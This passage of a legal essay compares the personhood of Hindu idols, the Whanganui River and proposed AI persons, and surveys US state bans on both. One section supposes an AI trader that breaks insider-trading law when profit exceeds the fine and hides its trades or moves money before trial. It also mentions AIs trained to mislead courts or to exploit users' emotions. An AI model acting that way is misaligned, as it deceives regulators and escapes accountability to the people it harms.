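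The same contrast can support the opposite conclusion. If the law lets an idol own property even though a human must perform every act for it, there should be less difficulty in letting an AI agent own property, since the agent can read a contract, negotiate the price and pay the bill. On this view, an AI agent would not need a shebait because it can act for itself.

Opponents think the shebait makes the arrangement safe. A person makes every decision attributed to the idol, and a court can question that person, replace them, or make them repay what they took. Some legal scholars accept idols and companies as legal persons but not robots, because they think a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights and must be subject to the sanctions that the law applies to human beings. An idol passes this test only if the shebait's knowledge and liability count as the idol's, and by the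 same reasoning a robot with a human manager should pass too. The objection is much stronger against a robot that has no manager.

If such a robot harmed someone, it couldn't be imprisoned in any sense that would matter to the victim, and an apology from it would be worth little. It could pay damages if it had money, but that money could be gone within days. A court could not always hold the people behind it liable, as it might with a company, because there might be no such people. Even rich backers would not guarantee payment. In the 1980s the International Tin Council, through which a group of governments traded in tin, collapsed with large debts. Its creditors sued the governments in England and lost, because their contracts were with the Council.

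Kurki is more hopeful about sanctions in a 2019 chapter. An AI trader might understand the law against insider trading but break it whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Raising the fine would change its behaviour. So would a threat to switch it off, even if it had no fear of death, because it couldn't pursue its goals while off. Kurki's later book mentions reprogramming and a kind of forced labour as further penalties.

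This shows that punishing an AI could make sense, but not that it would work well. Deterrence depends on the system expecting to be caught, and a trader that calculates this way also has a reason to hide its trades or move its money before the trial. Building it to obey the law seems better. Kurki answers that some programmers will refuse to do this, and that a system built to obey may still get the law wrong. Both are likely enough, but a court could punish a programmer who refuses.

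Lawmakers could instead copy the law on idols more closely and let an AI hold property only if it had a human manager with a shebait's duties. Victims could then sue the manager for carelessness. On Kurki's account, though, the AI would no longer need to be a person, because there would again be a human administrator who could hold the rights.

The obvious manager for an AI's money is the company that built it, but that company might want the money for itself. It would also have an advantage over a shebait, because an AI, unlike an idol, could tell a judge what it wants, and the company might have trained it to give an answer that suits the company. A court would then have even more reason than the Privy Council had in 1925 to insist on a next friend with no stake in the outcome.

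## The Whanganui River and other rivers

The Privy Council called for an independent next friend only after the idol's managers had fallen out, whereas New Zealand's Parliament gave the Whanganui River a permanent representative in the same statute that made it a legal person. The idea of a guardian for nature goes back to *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), in which the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for forests, rivers and other natural objects, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. A guardian could sue a polluter on a river's behalf, and any damages would go into a fund for the river. Without a guardian, a lawsuit usually depended on somebody downstream who had suffered a loss of their own and could settle the case and keep the money.

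The New Zealand law also has an older source, a Māori claim to the river. Since Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, the Whanganui tribes (iwi) and clans (hapū) have maintained that they never knowingly gave up their rights in the river. The Crown admits to a long list of wrongs in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which settles the claim. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed the weirs Māori used to catch eels and lampreys, to make way for steamboats. In 1903 a coal-mining statute declared that the beds of all navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later the Crown diverted the headwaters into a hydroelectric scheme without consulting the iwi.

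The iwi fought over the riverbed in the courts and before a Royal Commission between 1938 and 1962. Several rulings found that they had held the bed in 1840. But they had to frame the case as a claim to own the bed, because English law had no way to express their belief that the river is a single whole and that they belong to it.

The Act adopts their description in section 12, which recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", comprising the river from the mountains to the sea and "all its physical and metaphysical elements". Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one.

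### What the river owns and who decides

An office called Te Pou Tupua acts in the river's name. Two people hold it, usually for three-year terms. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both jointly. Te Pou Tupua must act in the interests of Te Awa Tupua, report to the iwi and publish audited accounts every year. A separate strategy group of up to 17 members writes a plan for the river's health. It has seats for councils, iwi, conservationists, tourism and farming, and one for Genesis Energy, the company that runs the hydroelectric scheme.

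The river owns only the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, including the Crown's gravel and sand. It doesn't own the water, the fish, or the roads, railways and structures on the bed. Te Pou Tupua may not sell or mortgage this land, but can lease it for less than 35 years. Where the bed runs through a national park or a reserve, the land keeps that status, and the officials who managed it before still manage it instead of Te Pou Tupua.

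A farmer who wants to pump water from the river therefore doesn't need Te Pou Tupua's consent. The council decides the application, though it may treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party. A tour company that wants to build a jetty on the riverbed may need consent from both the council and Te Pou Tupua, because the river is the landowner.

One critic, Reynecke, argues that the river received little real power, and much of the Act supports this. Section 16 preserves existing private property rights and leaves water rights unchanged, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise. Existing permits also continue, so the hydroelectric scheme can keep taking water from the river's headwaters.

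The best reply is that the Act changes how officials must reach their decisions. A council preparing a regional plan must "recognise and provide for" the river's status. A council deciding on a single permit has a weaker duty, to have "particular regard" to it. In both cases the council keeps its discretion but must explain in writing how it complied. An unusual safeguard also requires the council to weigh harm to the river even if Te Pou Tupua, which represents the river, is an affected party and agrees to the project. The Act gives the river a strong right to a hearing and a landowner's veto over some uses of the bed, but it falls well short of giving the river control over the water.

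The Act also makes Te Pou Tupua responsible for the river's liabilities, but the two people who hold the office are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. Owning the bed does not make the river liable for contamination that occurred while the Crown held the land, or for structures and authorised activities that were already there. The Crown keeps any liabilities it already had for these. The Crown also contributed NZ$30 million to a fund for the river's health and well-being. Te Pou Tupua must distribute the Crown's money through competitive applications, but it can spend the income from that money, and any other donations, on its own work. The benefits go to the river and the people who live by it, and taxpayers have supplied most of the money.

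The first two people to hold the office were Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira, a Māori adviser and educator. A member's term could run out before anyone had appointed a successor, so in 2022 Parliament amended the Act to keep members in office until a successor is appointed. In 2024 a statute to speed up approvals for large projects added a law, presumably itself, to the list of those under which officials must provide for the river's status. By July 2026 Parliament had amended the Act several times but had not changed sections 12 and 14.

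### The Ganga and the Yamuna

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganga and Yamuna rivers to be legal persons. The judges reasoned from the status of idols, since Indian law already treated a Hindu deity as a juristic person. They also noted that Hindus worship both rivers and that the rivers badly needed protection. The court put three officials in the position of the rivers' parents: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganga, the state's chief secretary and its advocate general.

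The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers flow on through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. It also asked who would pay if flood victims sued a river. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling in July, less than four months after the High Court made it.

Extending personhood from idols to rivers was easier to justify in theology than in law. An idol that owns a temple normally has an endowment and a manager whose duties come from the donor's gift. The High Court gave the rivers duties and liabilities like those of a living human being, but no property to meet those liabilities. The rivers' guardians worked for the governments that the rivers would most often need to sue. New Zealand's negotiators had signed a detailed agreement on such matters in 2014, three years before the Act. The comparison suggests that declaring something a person is easier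 and less useful than deciding who represents it, what it owns and which debts it does not have to pay.

### An AI elder

Leibo and colleagues use the river as an example of an entity to which people can owe obligations. They borrow the philosopher Matthias Kramm's term "ethical ancestorialism", the view that descendants owe an ancestor care in return for having made them who they are. The ancestor doesn't have to be conscious or rational.

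Besides the family that keeps a dead grandmother's AI running, Leibo and colleagues imagine a small community where a single AI preserves the history, language and traditions. It has taught the children and advised the leaders for generations. Leibo and colleagues suggest that young people might come to see this "digital elder" as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it.

This would be weaker if, as Alexander and colleagues object, the person in a river case is really an organisation of human beings. A law for the elder would then create a body of villagers with duties concerning some software, and the software would remain an object.

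The wording of section 14 counts against the view that the legal person is really a human organisation. It makes Te Awa Tupua the legal person and requires Te Pou Tupua to act "on behalf of, and in the name of" it, which would be an odd way to describe an organisation acting for itself. Te Awa Tupua owns the riverbed, and the human organisations associated with it, including the office of Te Pou Tupua and the strategy group, have their own names and sections of the Act.

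Other sections give Alexander and colleagues some support. The Act defines Te Awa Tupua as the legal person "created by section 14", and Parliament did not create the river itself. The Act also deems the river and Te Pou Tupua to be the same person for tax purposes, though the need to deem them the same suggests that they are otherwise distinct. Section 13 describes Te Awa Tupua as a single entity made up of "many elements and communities", so it includes people, but it is still very different from an organisation with members and a board.

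Their main argument, that a legislature can abolish a legal person but not a river, seems to confuse a status with whatever has it. A government can take away a knighthood without getting rid of the person who held it, and Parliament could likewise repeal section 14 and leave behind a river that is no longer a person. Someone who thinks that only beings with interests can be persons may still deny that a river qualifies, but that is an objection to what Parliament did, and the text is fairly clear that Parliament tried to make the river a person.

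So a legislature could probably draft a law that made the elder itself the person. It would need a reason to, and the comparison with rivers is weaker on that point. Alexander and colleagues describe river personhood as a way to handle Indigenous land rights that suits the culture better than ordinary ownership does. In the Act, the Crown acknowledges that recognising Te Awa Tupua rests on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi, and it apologises for having ignored them. AI has no comparable tradition behind it, and no legislature owes a community redress for taking away its AI elder.

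Leibo and colleagues can answer that every tradition has a beginning and that their story is about great-grandchildren. That is fair, but a company can design an AI to win people's affection, which no one can do with a river. Leibo and colleagues warn that companion AIs built to form emotional bonds can exploit their users. If a family's sense of duty were enough to secure legal protection, the company that charged for running the AI grandmother would have good reason to encourage that feeling. A legislature would want to know whether the attachment would have arisen without the company's efforts.

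It would also have to decide what the family owed a duty to. The Whanganui sometimes changes course, so under the Act certain Crown land that becomes riverbed passes to Te Awa Tupua, and former Crown land that is no longer riverbed can return to the Crown. An AI elder could change far more, because its provider might replace the underlying model every year. After ten replacements, the family might be caring for little more than a name and an archive of diaries.

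The family can get much of what it wants without personhood. Relatives can own the system together and agree to maintain it, as people do with graves and letters. Personhood would add protection against the owners themselves, like the rule that nobody may sell the riverbed. That could matter if one heir wanted to delete the system representing the grandmother and the others did not, though a narrower law against deletion might work equally well.

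### States that ban both

Some American legislatures have instead denied legal personhood to both rivers and AI in the same statute. Utah's H.B. 249, which took effect in May 2024, bars courts, agencies, local councils and the state legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood in any of 11 categories. The list begins with artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and bodies of water, and also includes land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Idaho did much the same in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects".

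"Inanimate objects" would presumably include a carved idol and a ship as well, so either list rules out the ship, the idol and the river together. (American ships remain open to arrest, because maritime liens are a matter of federal law.)

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted four states with laws against AI personhood on 1 September 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Legislators had introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. North Dakota's bill began as a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, also defines "person". It excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines, but does not mention rivers. So only Idaho and Utah have outright bans on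 personhood for both AI and bodies of water.

More such laws may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill was placed on the Senate's calendar on 21 April, the last action listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's 11 categories, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

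AI was not the main target of the early laws. When Utah's House voted 58 to 11 for H.B. 249, campaigners were promoting a law to recognise the Great Salt Lake's right to exist, Inside Climate News reported in *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*. Washington's bill came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

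The newer bills concentrate on AI. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, for example, would declare all AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marriage and personhood. A legislature can decide whether an AI may marry, since marriage is a legal status, but its vote does not affect whether an AI can feel anything, which is a question of fact.

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah laws show that personhood is a political tool with no stable meaning. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, told a Senate committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". But companies remain legal persons in Utah, and Idaho's law expressly protects them. In Liebman's view, legislators have put human superiority and capitalism ahead of a consistent theory of personhood.

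The refusal to grant AI personhood can be read more charitably. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", which is close to Chesterman's worry about accountability. A legislature can consistently keep companies as persons because they are useful and refuse AI because it might shield its makers from accountability. But that reason doesn't explain why Utah lists AI with lakes and the weather, since a polluter gains nothing from a lake's right to sue. Utah's list is connected by the legislature's disapproval of rights that somebody had proposed for a few of its items.

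The Whanganui is a legal person and the Great Salt Lake cannot be one because of politics, not because of any difference between the two bodies of water. New Zealand had a treaty, a dispute more than a century old and a government that wanted to settle, whereas most Utah legislators opposed the campaign for personhood. Personhood is a political choice in this sense, but legislators can still make it for better or worse reasons. A later legislature can ordinarily repeal H.B. 249, even though the law names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood. The Regulatory Review's article proposes a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it. That seems sensible, because the reasons for a law can easily lapse while it stays in force if nobody has to revisit it.

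For now the bans mainly restrict judges, who might otherwise extend personhood case by case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, sued Utah in January 2025, arguing that the legislature cannot dictate legal conclusions to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026. A victory would let Utah's judges decide for themselves whether a chimpanzee, a lake or an AI is a legal person.
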